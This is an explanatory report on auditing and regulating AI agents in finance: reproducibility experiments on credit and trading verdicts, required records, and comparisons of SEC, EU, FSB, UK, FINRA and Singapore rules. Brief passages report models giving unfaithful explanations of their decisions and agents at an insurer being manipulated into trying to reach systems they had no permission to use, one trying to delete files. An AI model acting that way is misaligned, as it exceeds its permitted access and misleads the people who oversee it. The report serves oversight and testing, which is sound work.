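A firm can verify a decision by explaining it or by reproducing it. For Han, explaining a decision means tracing the action back to the inputs, tool results and rules that actually produced it. Reproducing it means rebuilding the decision process from the software, data and settings the firm kept. Firms largely control whether they can explain a decision, because they choose what to save. A firm that rents a model can't guarantee that it will be able to reproduce a decision, because the provider may replace the model or withdraw the settings needed to rerun it.

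Passing work from one agent to another makes it harder to decide who is responsible and to prove what the system did. When one agent summarises a client's file for the next, later agents can't recover what the summary left out. Han shows that if each later stage passes on at most a fixed fraction of the information about the original case, the losses multiply. If that fraction is 80%, at most 41% of the information is left after four such stages.

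Han also calculates the minimum a firm must store. Suppose four equally likely lines of reasoning could have led to the same sale. To tell them apart afterwards, the record has to hold at least two bits of information, equivalent to two yes-or-no answers. Meeting this minimum doesn't guarantee that the firm can identify the reasoning, because even gigabytes of records may have nothing to do with the decision.

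### Four studies of the gap

The latest version of Han's paper, from September 2026, reports four studies. Two of them use 32 invented cases, eight each from credit, trading, money-laundering checks and portfolio rebalancing.

The first study, by Han, tested how verdicts change when a provider updates its model. Han gave the same cases and instructions to four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, which came out over 185 days, and ran each case three times per release. The second release reached the same usual verdict as the first in all 32 cases. Agreement fell to 29 of 32 for the third and fourth releases, and every changed verdict was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". Different cases changed in each of those two releases, so a stable overall score could not be used to identify which past decisions needed another look.

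Han also tried to remove the randomness from the models' answers, which is often done by setting a control called temperature to zero. A small model on Han's own computer gave its usual verdict in all 320 runs at that setting, while a hosted Claude Haiku model gave a different verdict once in 320. The newest Opus model rejected requests that set temperature to zero. On its default settings, it gave a different verdict once in 960 runs, changing a clear loan approval into a referral to a human. Han treats these single deviations as proof that hosted models don't guarantee the same answer every time, not as estimates of how often they fail.

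The second study kept the model fixed and varied the number of agents working on each case. At temperature zero, a single agent and a chain of ten agents each gave the same verdicts every time, but they agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. A firm could therefore substantially change its trading decisions by rearranging its agents, without changing its written policy.

Han tested arrangements of one to 50 agents at default settings. The average share of runs that matched the usual verdict for a case fell from 91% with one agent to 75% with five, then rose to 87.5% with 40. The rise was misleading because the larger system had begun to give similar answers to different cases. With 40 agents, it escalated all eight money-laundering cases, including those that a single agent had cleared. The full record of the agents' work was never identical across all repeats of a case.

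The third study used no language model. Han built two versions of a simple statistical credit model, the second with more training data, and tested both on 1,937 real applications for home-equity credit. Their overall accuracy was almost identical, but they made different decisions on 23 applicants. The older version estimated one applicant's risk at 0.5580, above the cutoff of 0.55, and refused the loan. The newer one estimated it at 0.5488 and referred the applicant to a human. Each version repeated its answer ten times out of ten, so a bank could have reproduced the refusal exactly, but only if it had kept the older version.

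The fourth study looked again at chains of agents, using 32 of the real applications. The older credit model had refused 12 of these, referred 10 and approved 10. Han ran two language models on them, and the table covers the smaller one.

| Arrangement | Average share of runs matching the usual verdict | Usual verdicts on the 32 applications |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, temperature zero | 100% | Approve 32 |
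| One agent, default settings | 86% | Approve 32 |
| Ten agents, default settings | 62% | Refuse 19, refer 13 |
| 50 agents, default settings | 74% | Refuse 30, refer 2 |

The first arrangement scored perfectly for consistency, and its full records matched in every case, but it approved everyone. An auditor who measured only consistency would have passed it. The larger language model referred 30 of the 32 applications when Han used 50 agents.

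### Should evidence cap authority?

Han concludes that a firm should give a system no more authority than its retained evidence can justify, however capable the system is. If the evidence falls short, the firm can reduce the system's authority, for example by requiring approval for large trades. It can also keep better records of the whole chain, or preserve the exact model and data so that it can rerun the decision. If the provider won't release the model, the firm can run a different one on its own computers or delegate less.

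Han also wants firms to renew a system's authorisation whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence changes materially. An annual review would be too slow, because reproducibility can be lost on the day of an update. Shajari's software also reacts to such changes, but it checks whether old test results still justify the agent's future trades, while Han is concerned with whether the firm can still account for past trades.

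The four studies show that the problem can arise, but not how often. Only eight of the invented cases involved trading, and no system in the studies placed a real order. Most of the multi-agent tests used small models (three and eight billion parameters) because the leading commercial model did not allow the necessary settings. Larger arrangements also differed in text volume and number of calls, so Han can't attribute the loss of distinctions to chain length alone. Han measured reproducibility but not how faithful the explanations were, and did not test the claim about authority on any firm's decisions.

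Courts and supervisors often accept a reconstruction of a human adviser's decision from notes, emails and testimony, even though nobody can rerun the decision. A full record of what an AI agent did may likewise satisfy an auditor, even if the model would answer differently today. Han acknowledges that failing to repeat a result doesn't show that the original process can't be reconstructed. The case for capping an agent's authority is therefore strong where a firm has lost its records, and weaker where it kept them but can't rerun the model. The cap is also only an upper limit, because a firm could document a reckless agent perfectly and still have no good reason to let it trade.

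### What the record has to hold

A useful record lets someone who wasn't there work out what happened and who could have prevented it. For the $30,000 order, that takes seven things:

| Item | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The mandate in force that day, with the saver's exact words | Whether she asked for a fund or left the choice to the agent |
| Model version, instructions and settings | Whether an update had just changed the agent's behaviour |
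| Inputs, as the agent received them | Whether a data supplier gave the wrong ticker |
| Tool calls and replies | What the agent searched for, what came back, and what it sent to the broker |
| Checks, with the rules applied and the results | Whether any list of permitted securities covered the order |
| Approvals, with the screen that the approver saw | Whether that person could have noticed the mistake |
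| Changes to limits, permissions and software, with who made them | Whether someone had recently removed the list |

The firm has to keep copies of the inputs, because a web page or price feed may have changed by the time anyone investigates. If several agents worked on the order, the firm also needs every message that passed between them, because one missing handoff can prevent it from reconstructing the chain. The last row would protect people like the adviser by bringing the managers who cancelled the custodian feed into the investigation.

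The agent must not be able to edit the record. A separate checking program, like the one Gong and colleagues designed, can store its own part of the record. The firm can then always establish why it allowed an order, even if it never learns why the model proposed it.

### Why the model's own reasons are not enough

An agent can fluently explain why it bought the mining shares, but the explanation may not reflect what led to the order. It may describe the shares as a low-cost way to own companies around the world, which would be a good reason to buy the fund. Han cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which language models gave plausible reasoning but left out a cue that had influenced their answers.

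In Han's tests, the Opus model changed its verdict on the loan in one run out of 960, and it defended the referral by citing a single missed payment in the applicant's history. A reviewer who saw only that run would probably have found the reason sensible. Asking the current model to explain an older model's decision is even less reliable, because the explanation may be accurate for the current model but irrelevant to the older one.

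A firm can test a stated reason if it has kept the original system. Han did this with the old credit model, changing one factor at a time in the refused application. Each of three changes brought the risk below 0.55 and turned the refusal into a referral, which was consistent with the stated reasons. For the mining shares, a firm could correct the ticker in the saved search result and run the agent again. If the agent then buys the fund, the search result probably caused the mistake. With a hosted model, the firm should repeat the test many times, because one different answer might be due to chance.

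Han treats a firm's ability to explain a decision as the share of the relevant steps it recorded multiplied by how faithfully those records reflect the real process. If a firm records 90% of the steps but the records are only 50% faithful, the result is 45%. If the records have no connection to the real process, the result is zero however many the firm collects.

### What good records cost

Han argues that keeping full records reduces a system's speed, flexibility and scope. Han calls this loss the verifiability tax but doesn't measure it. Storage is probably a small part of the tax. If a desk makes 400 decisions a day and each record takes two megabytes, a year of 250 trading days needs about 200 gigabytes, which fits on one cheap drive. Protecting the files costs more, because they contain clients' financial details and would be valuable to a thief.

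Saving the record before each order goes out might add a few hundredths of a second, which hardly matters to an agent that takes several seconds to choose an order. A firm that competes in millionths of a second can't wait that long, but its algorithms usually follow fixed code, so it can instead save each version of the code and the market data and reconstruct the orders later. Saving records after the order goes out also avoids the delay, but a crash could then destroy the last few records, which investigators would need most.

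Model changes may be the largest burden. Han's four Opus releases mean three changes in about 26 weeks. If a firm restricts the agent for two weeks while it tests each new release, the agent has reduced authority for six of those weeks, nearly a quarter of the time. The firm can avoid most of this if the provider keeps the old release available during the tests.

A firm that runs a model on its own computers does not depend on a provider, but it may have to accept a weaker model. The small model that gave identical output every time on Han's computer also approved all 32 credit applications. For a large trade, a firm might reasonably prefer a stronger hosted model, with complete records and a person's approval, to a weaker one it can rerun at will.

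Firms can more safely cut spending on reviewing records than on keeping them, because nobody knows in advance which order will go wrong. A three-hour investigation costing $300 makes little sense for a $200 purchase of Ford shares unless the same mistake may affect other clients. Without a record of the purchase, the firm can't find out whether other clients are affected.

People who bring a claim often don't hold the evidence they need. Better Markets describes a lawsuit in which families accuse the insurer UnitedHealth of using an AI model with a known 90% error rate to deny care to elderly patients. The court let the case proceed and ordered the company to give the families access to the algorithm, but few people would sue over $12,000 to get that access. For the saver who built her own agent, the evidence is also split up. The broker has her order, the model's provider may have the conversation,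 and the ticker tool may have kept nothing. Unless she saves a record of every step herself from the first day, she may never find out which of them made the mistake.

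## What do financial supervisors require, and where do they disagree?

Licensed firms have less choice than private savers about whether to set limits and keep records. American and European law already requires many of the controls that a trading agent needs, because regulators wrote rules for ordinary trading algorithms well before language models could place orders. Most documents that discuss AI agents by name are guidance that firms may follow or adapt.

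### What American brokers must block

The SEC's 2010 market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers that trade on an exchange or similar system, or that give customers access to one. These brokers must have automatic controls that reject an order if it would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, has an implausible price or size, or looks like a duplicate. Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use its connection, and its surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately.

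The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", apart from some regulatory checks that it may pass to another registered broker. Neither a hedge fund that trades through the broker nor the fund's AI agent can therefore raise the fund's limit. The rule sets no figures, so each broker chooses its own thresholds and must be able to show that they are appropriate. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually.

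The rule doesn't require a person to approve any order, and it doesn't expressly require a kill switch. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers under the SEC, recommended kill switches in its 2015 guidance on algorithmic trading. An order from an AI agent gets the same checks as one from a person, so the rule applied to agents from the start.

The rule mainly protects the broker and the market. When the saver's agent bought $30,000 of mining shares instead of a world fund, its order would have passed every check, because the saver had the money, the price was close to the last trade, and the order was not a duplicate.

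### What Europe requires of trading algorithms

The EU's rules are more detailed. RTS 6, a regulation that took effect in January 2018, covers investment firms whose computers decide details such as whether and when to send an order, at what price and in what quantity, with little or no human involvement. An AI agent that chooses and places a firm's trades fits this description, but a program that only proposes trades for a person to decide on generally doesn't. This gives firms an incentive to have people approve trades even if they barely review them. The adviser who approves 90 proposals in 15 minutes could claim that people make the decisions at her firm, so the rules don't apply.

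Before a firm uses a new or substantially updated algorithm, the firm must test it away from the live market, and someone designated by senior management must authorise its use. The tests must show that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and still works under market stress. At first the algorithm may trade only within preset limits, such as a maximum number of securities. The firm must also check each year that its systems can handle twice the peak message volume of the previous six months.

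Language models make these tests harder to pass honestly. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the consultation draft to which JPMorganChase replied, points out that a small change of wording can greatly change a model's output, and that some tasks have no verified right answer. Testers of an agent also have to judge whether its steps were appropriate, even if it reached its goal. The draft describes a large bank that postponed a machine-learning model for its trading business after tests showed that it didn't consistently beat the existing model and that its training data didn't resemble the data it would meet in use. A firm's tests are of little use unless it is willing to postpone a model that does poorly on them.

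RTS 6 requires automatic limits on the price, value and volume of a live algorithm's orders, and on the number of messages it sends. The firm must also cap how many times a strategy can repeat itself. When the algorithm reaches the cap, it stops until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A working cap would have stopped the old Power Peg code at Knight, which kept filling orders that were already complete.

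The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor trading in real time, and their systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. If staff had read it at once, an alert that fast would have cut the invented fund's response time to its faulty agent from 12 minutes to about seven, within the fund's 8.3-minute limit.

RTS 6 also requires a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders. The firm must know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Its continuity plan must include ways of managing the positions that remain.

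Two further requirements deal with the gradual widening of authority. A firm may override its controls to send a blocked order only temporarily, for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team has checked it and a designated person has authorised it. For each material change to their trading software, firms must also record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. But if an outside provider updates a hosted model without telling the firm, the firm may not know there is a change to record.

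### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further than trading rules on what a system's supervisors must be able to do. Developers must design a high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when something is wrong, stay alert to automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

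A system can stop halfway through a hedge, so the meaning of "safe state" matters. The developer has to work out what it means for each use. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, except in some uses of remote biometric identification. Firms that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the logs the system produces.

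Few financial uses count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Its list covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It omits trading and portfolio management. The human oversight duties in Article 14 therefore apply to a lender whose model refuses a loan, but not to a firm whose agent manages $30 million of clients' shares. The list omits such agents because it is meant to protect people's rights, health and safety, but they can still do clients a good deal of harm.

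These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date covers the credit and insurance uses.

### What the FSB changed between June and October

The FSB coordinates national financial authorities but can't bind firms. It published its draft practices for AI adoption on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. Turner (2026), in *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services*, lists 12 voluntary practices, four on governing AI across an organisation and eight on managing it from selection to retirement. The law firm Skadden, in its briefing on the draft, *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expects the practices to influence what supervisors ask for.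 Law firms have a commercial reason to take voluntary guidance seriously, but a supervisor judging whether a bank's controls are reasonable may well compare them with an agreed international list.

The June draft describes several ways to oversee AI. A person can approve every decision, which the FSB thinks might suit health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed. People can also step in only when necessary, for example when a customer becomes frustrated with a chatbot. For highly autonomous systems such as agents, managers can decide how much freedom the system has and set its boundaries. The draft also mentions AI that alerts people to problems, ways for customers to appeal against a decision, and kill switches, which it defines to include a gradual return from autonomous to human operation as well as a complete shutdown.

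For agents that handle money, the draft suggested having one or two people approve transactions above a set value, keeping audit trails, and restricting access to payment systems so that a person has to make the payment. Other steps would give each agent its own identifier, prohibit some actions outright, and limit which outside systems an agent can reach until the firm is confident that the agent can use them safely.

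Under the draft, firms would also watch for agents that go beyond their task, such as one that searches more customer records than it needs. Firms would record the tools and data each agent used, its reasoning at each decision, and what it counted as success.

In October the FSB strengthened the parts on agents because of comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. It says firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, and it calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. According to the Greek business site Infocom, the intensity should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system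 is.

The change is smaller than the headlines suggest, because the June draft already mentioned approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's original scope. The draft described approval as one of several things that firms do, while the final version recommends that each firm decide in advance when to require it. For example, an advisory firm might require approval for any sale above $50,000, any payment to a new account, and every trade in the first month after its provider changes the model.

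These triggers would not have prevented the $80,000 bond sale in month 18 of the invented case, because the adviser saw and approved it. The FSB's draft addressed this kind of failure by calling oversight meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggested that firms measure and reward the quality of reviewers' decisions, and investigate reviewers who approve everything unchanged. Neither measure would have restored the firm's cancelled feed from the custodian.

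### Synthetic employees

The June draft suggested that, as agents spread through a firm, it should adapt its personnel controls and processes to treat them as "synthetic employees". The idea has some practical appeal because agents need controls similar to those firms already use for their staff. Firms give each employee a login, a job description, a manager, a spending limit and an annual review, and remove their access when they leave.

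The October version drops the phrase. CNA reports that firms should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gets new tools or prompts.

This second point is probably the stronger reason for the change. An agent that has only read account statements for a year poses a different risk as soon as someone connects it to a payment system, and an annual staff review would miss that new risk. Comparing agents to staff could also encourage managers to blame the agent, which can't lose a bonus or a licence.

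The useful parts of the comparison still hold without the phrase. The draft listed individual identifiers and minimal access rights separately, and a firm can apply both without thinking of the software as a colleague. Turner describes a case study from the final report in which tests at a large life insurer showed that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found this weakness by trying to break the agent before using it, and a background check and a job description would not have revealed it.

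### How much can people approve?

These supervisors all accept that people should be able to intervene, but they differ on how closely people need to be involved in each action. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the June draft to mean that reviewing every decision an agent makes doesn't scale. An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them, so firms may need another AI agent to help monitor them.

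Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England regards human approval of every action as unrealistic, and the arithmetic supports her view. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to rebalance a portfolio and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, with independent mistakes. The chance of at least one mistake is about 18%. A person who spent 30 seconds checking each step would need 100 minutes for a single rebalance, and would probably stop paying attention long before the end.

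The Asian Banker's interpretation is slightly too strong, though, because the same draft keeps approval for high-risk actions and large transactions. In practice, the draft separates the 200 steps from the few orders they produce. Software can check that the agent read the right account and used current prices, and a person can look at the $80,000 sale.

Under the draft, firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. This is harder to apply when the accountable person saw only the information a monitoring agent selected. The draft partly addresses this by asking firms to assign the monitoring of a system to staff who didn't design or develop it.

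### Named people in Britain

British financial regulators have so far relied mostly on general rules that apply whatever technology a firm uses. The most important of these for holding individuals responsible is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. A firm needs the regulators' approval before someone takes a top job, and each senior manager has a written statement of the business areas they answer for. Regulators can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the firm from breaking a rule in one of those areas. Firms must also certify that the people who approve or monitor trading algorithms are fit for that work.

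The regime has no separate post for AI, so whoever runs the business that uses a trading agent is normally responsible for it. This avoids giving all AI to one technology manager, who might know the software but not the bond market. However, an agent that reads client files, selects investments and sends orders crosses several managers' areas. If a data fault makes it sell the wrong fund, the heads of technology, advice and trading could each argue that another should have prevented it. A firm can reduce the risk of such a dispute by writing down who may stop the agent and who must approve a change to its model.

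In practice, whether a manager took "reasonable steps" depends heavily on evidence. A manager who can produce test results, records of refused changes and the dates of switch-off drills is in a much better position than one who relied on the provider's assurances. Regulators judge the steps after the harm, so the manager can't be certain beforehand how much will be enough.

### FINRA and Singapore

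In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, and take so many steps that the result is hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where a person should be involved, track what agents do, monitor which systems they can reach, and restrict their actions. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA considers its existing rules to apply to AI, so a broker must still supervise the business for which it uses an agent.

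An existing FINRA rule generally requires a broker's staff to register as securities traders and pass an exam if they are mainly responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing an algorithmic strategy for trading shares. If a broker buys an agent from a software company, the engineers who know the model best will usually work outside the broker, so the rule doesn't cover them.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents in all industries. It asks organisations to assess and limit the risks before they start, for example by restricting which tools an agent can use and making sure they can take it offline. It also asks them to require a person's approval at important checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions, and to check whether those approvals remain effective over time. Finally, it asks them to divide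 responsibility among their own teams and outside suppliers, and to tell users what an agent can do.

This attention to users is unusual because most financial guidance covers the person who reviews an agent for the firm and mentions the client who types "invest this sensibly" only as someone to protect.

### What the industry wants

Large financial firms mostly support the FSB's approach because it leaves the details to them. JPMorganChase told the FSB that it strongly agreed with practices that focus on outcomes and are proportionate to a system's use and impact. The Global Financial Markets Association, a lobby group for large banks and brokers, asked for principles that don't depend on the technology. It also did not want the practices or case studies to become prescriptive (GFMA, 2026).

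The Institute of International Finance (IIF), another industry body, also praised the draft in its *Response to Consultation*, calling its treatment of benefits and risks fair and balanced and welcoming its point that avoiding AI can create risks too. The IIF wanted the final report to explicitly mention defensive uses such as cybersecurity. According to PYMNTS, the final report warns that firms that don't adopt AI may be less able to detect and manage cyber threats.

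The firms have a reasonable argument against detailed rules. A fixed approval threshold of $100,000 would cover almost every trade at a pension fund and almost none at a small advisory firm. The FSB draft already scales its practices, with higher expectations for large, connected institutions and for critical uses. Detailed rules can also become outdated as technology changes. This may happen to the definition of algorithmic trading in RTS 6 if more systems have a person who clicks "approve".

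But the firm that sets the triggers also gains from setting them loosely. Each request for approval takes staff time today, while the loss it might prevent is uncertain and may fall on a client. Firms can also err through neglect. Knight's $2 million limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders, even though the market access rule already required automatic controls that would block them. More detailed wording in the rule would not have helped a firm that didn't comply with the general wording, but it might have helped an examiner find the fault before the losses.

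In 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed Regulation AT, which would have required some trading firms to register and set specific controls for algorithmic trading. It withdrew the proposal in 2020 and instead adopted general principles that require exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. The principles give exchanges freedom to adapt, but an AI agent trading futures may face quite different checks from one trading shares through an American broker, or from the same agent at an investment firm in Frankfurt.

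### The requirements side by side

The FSB entries in this table combine the October triggers for approval with the controls described in the June draft.

| Source | Human approval | Limits | Stopping | Records | Named responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5, binding on brokers | None required for orders | Credit or capital, price, size, duplicates | Blocks orders; no express kill switch | Written controls and reviews | Chief executive certifies each year |
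| RTS 6, binding on EU investment firms | Before first use or a substantial update | Price, value, volume, messages, repetition | Cancels any or all unexecuted orders | Software changes, with who made and approved them | Designated person authorises use; trader in charge monitors |
| EU AI Act, binding on high-risk uses from December 2027 | Not for each decision, but people can override | No trading limits | Stop button that leads to a safe state | Automatic logs | Firm assigns trained people with authority |
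| UK senior managers regime, binding | None specific to AI | None specific to AI | None specific to AI | Statement of each manager's responsibilities | Senior manager for each area |
| FSB practices, voluntary | Risk-based triggers | Prohibited actions, transaction value, access | Shutdown or gradual return to people | Audit trails and key steps | Staff for each stage |
| FINRA's report, no new duties | Firms consider where people are needed | Restrictions on agents' actions | No specific method | Tracking of agents' actions | Existing duty to supervise |
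| Singapore's framework, voluntary | Important checkpoints | Tools and access | Ability to take agents offline | Monitoring and logs | Division among teams and suppliers |

Ordinary orders need little human approval because automatic limits are faster than people and don't tire, so it matters less that the binding rules look weakest on approval in the table. Voluntary guidance covers decisions that limits handle badly, such as whether an agent should pay a new recipient. For British firms that trade by algorithm, other rules, including a British version of RTS 6, fill some of the gaps shown by the UK regime's empty cells.

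### What licensed firms can still get wrong

A firm could follow everything in the table and still let real authority pass to its assistant. RTS 6 requires someone to authorise a substantial update to a trading algorithm, but cancelling a feed from the custodian or leaving an analyst's post empty isn't such an update. The FSB draft comes closer to addressing this, asking firms to keep reviewing their governance and to check whether their reviewers are effective. Turner notes that the FSB also lists the loss of staff skills among the risks of AI. None of these documents requires a firm to prove that its staff could do the agent's work for a week, although such a test would fit naturally in the continuity plans that RTS 6 requires.

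Limits across several brokers are another weak point, because each American broker has to enforce thresholds only on the orders it handles. Under RTS 6, European investment firms are expected to apply their own risk limits across the whole firm. An American hedge fund with accounts at six brokers may have to rely on its own risk managers to apply limits across all six.

The rules also require less proof than Han does. They require logs, audit trails and records of changes, but none requires a firm to be able to rerun a past decision on the model that made it. The FSB draft instead calls for contracts with AI providers to include rights to information and audits, and a way to end the contract. Under the draft, a firm that can't get enough information should test more, limit the AI to less important uses, or supervise it more closely, and may decide not to use it at all.

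A bank with a large contract can insist on such terms. The three advisers in the invented firm probably can't, although the draft mentions audits shared by several firms, which could help them. Proportionality may also work against their clients. The firm is small and poses no danger to the financial system, so it could reasonably adopt only a few of the practices, but the bond fund may hold most of the client's savings. Under the draft, firms should consider the importance of each use as well as their own size. A small firm would have to judge that importance honestly, even when its size seems to justify doing less.

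### Agents that private investors build themselves

The largest gap concerns the saver who rents a model, connects a free ticker-lookup tool, and lets the agent trade in her own account. Almost every requirement in the table falls on a firm. She has no duties under the market access rule because she isn't a broker. RTS 6 covers investment firms, and European law generally exempts people who trade their own money through a broker, unless they have direct electronic access to a trading venue or use high-frequency techniques. She has no duties as a user under the AI Act because it excludes personal, non-professional use. The FSB's practices are for financial institutions, and the British rules on senior managers don't cover her.

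The broker still gives her some protection. An American broker that gives her access to an exchange must block orders that exceed her credit limit or have an implausible price. But the limits it chooses may have little to do with how much she can afford to lose. If she has $30,000 in her account, a $30,000 limit is sensible for the broker, even if losing $3,000 would leave her unable to pay her rent.

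American brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade. An outside agent's choice of shares isn't a recommendation by the broker. This is less clear when the broker offers the agent inside its own app and lets customers pick the model, as Robinhood now does. An agent that buys $200 of Ford shares at the customer's request is only carrying out an order. But if the customer asks what to buy, and the agent answers and then buys it, a regulator could reasonably ask whether the broker made a recommendation. The broker would probably reply that the customer chose the model and wrote the instructions.

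The company that supplies the model might need a licence. In the United States and the EU, a business that manages individual clients' investments for a fee usually needs to register or obtain authorisation. A company that sells an agent to run people's portfolios would have trouble arguing that this requirement doesn't apply to it. A general-purpose model is harder to classify, because its developer also sells it for writing emails and fixing software, and may not know that a customer has connected it to a brokerage account. The ticker tool's developer may have published it for free and never had a customer.

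In January 2026 the FCA launched a review of AI in retail financial services, led by Sheldon Mills, including the effects of AI agents that act for consumers. These agents are awkward for a conduct regulator, which usually works by making firms treat customers well, because the software may not come from a financial firm.

Regulators could put more duties on brokers, because every order from a home-made agent has to pass through one. A broker that offers a separate connection for agents, as Robinhood does, can recognise their orders. It could require customers to set a total loss limit and an expiry date before an agent places its first trade, and it could show them a record of each order and who or what sent it. These limits would be fairly easy to enforce, because the software needs only the balance and the date.

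It would work less well if the agent logs in to the ordinary website with the customer's password, because the agent would then look like the customer to the broker. Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised agents of this kind, but it has to detect them first, and a strict rule for agents that identify themselves would give some customers a reason to use ones that don't. Brokers would also have to decide how to treat simple automatic instructions, such as buying $100 of a fund every month, which have existed for decades and need no new protection.

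A rule that made the saver responsible for testing and record-keeping, as a firm is, would be hard to enforce and would seem excessive for a $500 account. People may lawfully make bad investments with their own money. The case for stepping in is stronger where she didn't choose the risk, for example because the agent went beyond her instructions or the broker switched on borrowing by default. Under the present rules, an agent that goes beyond her instructions is mostly her own problem, unless she can show that a company broke a promise to her.
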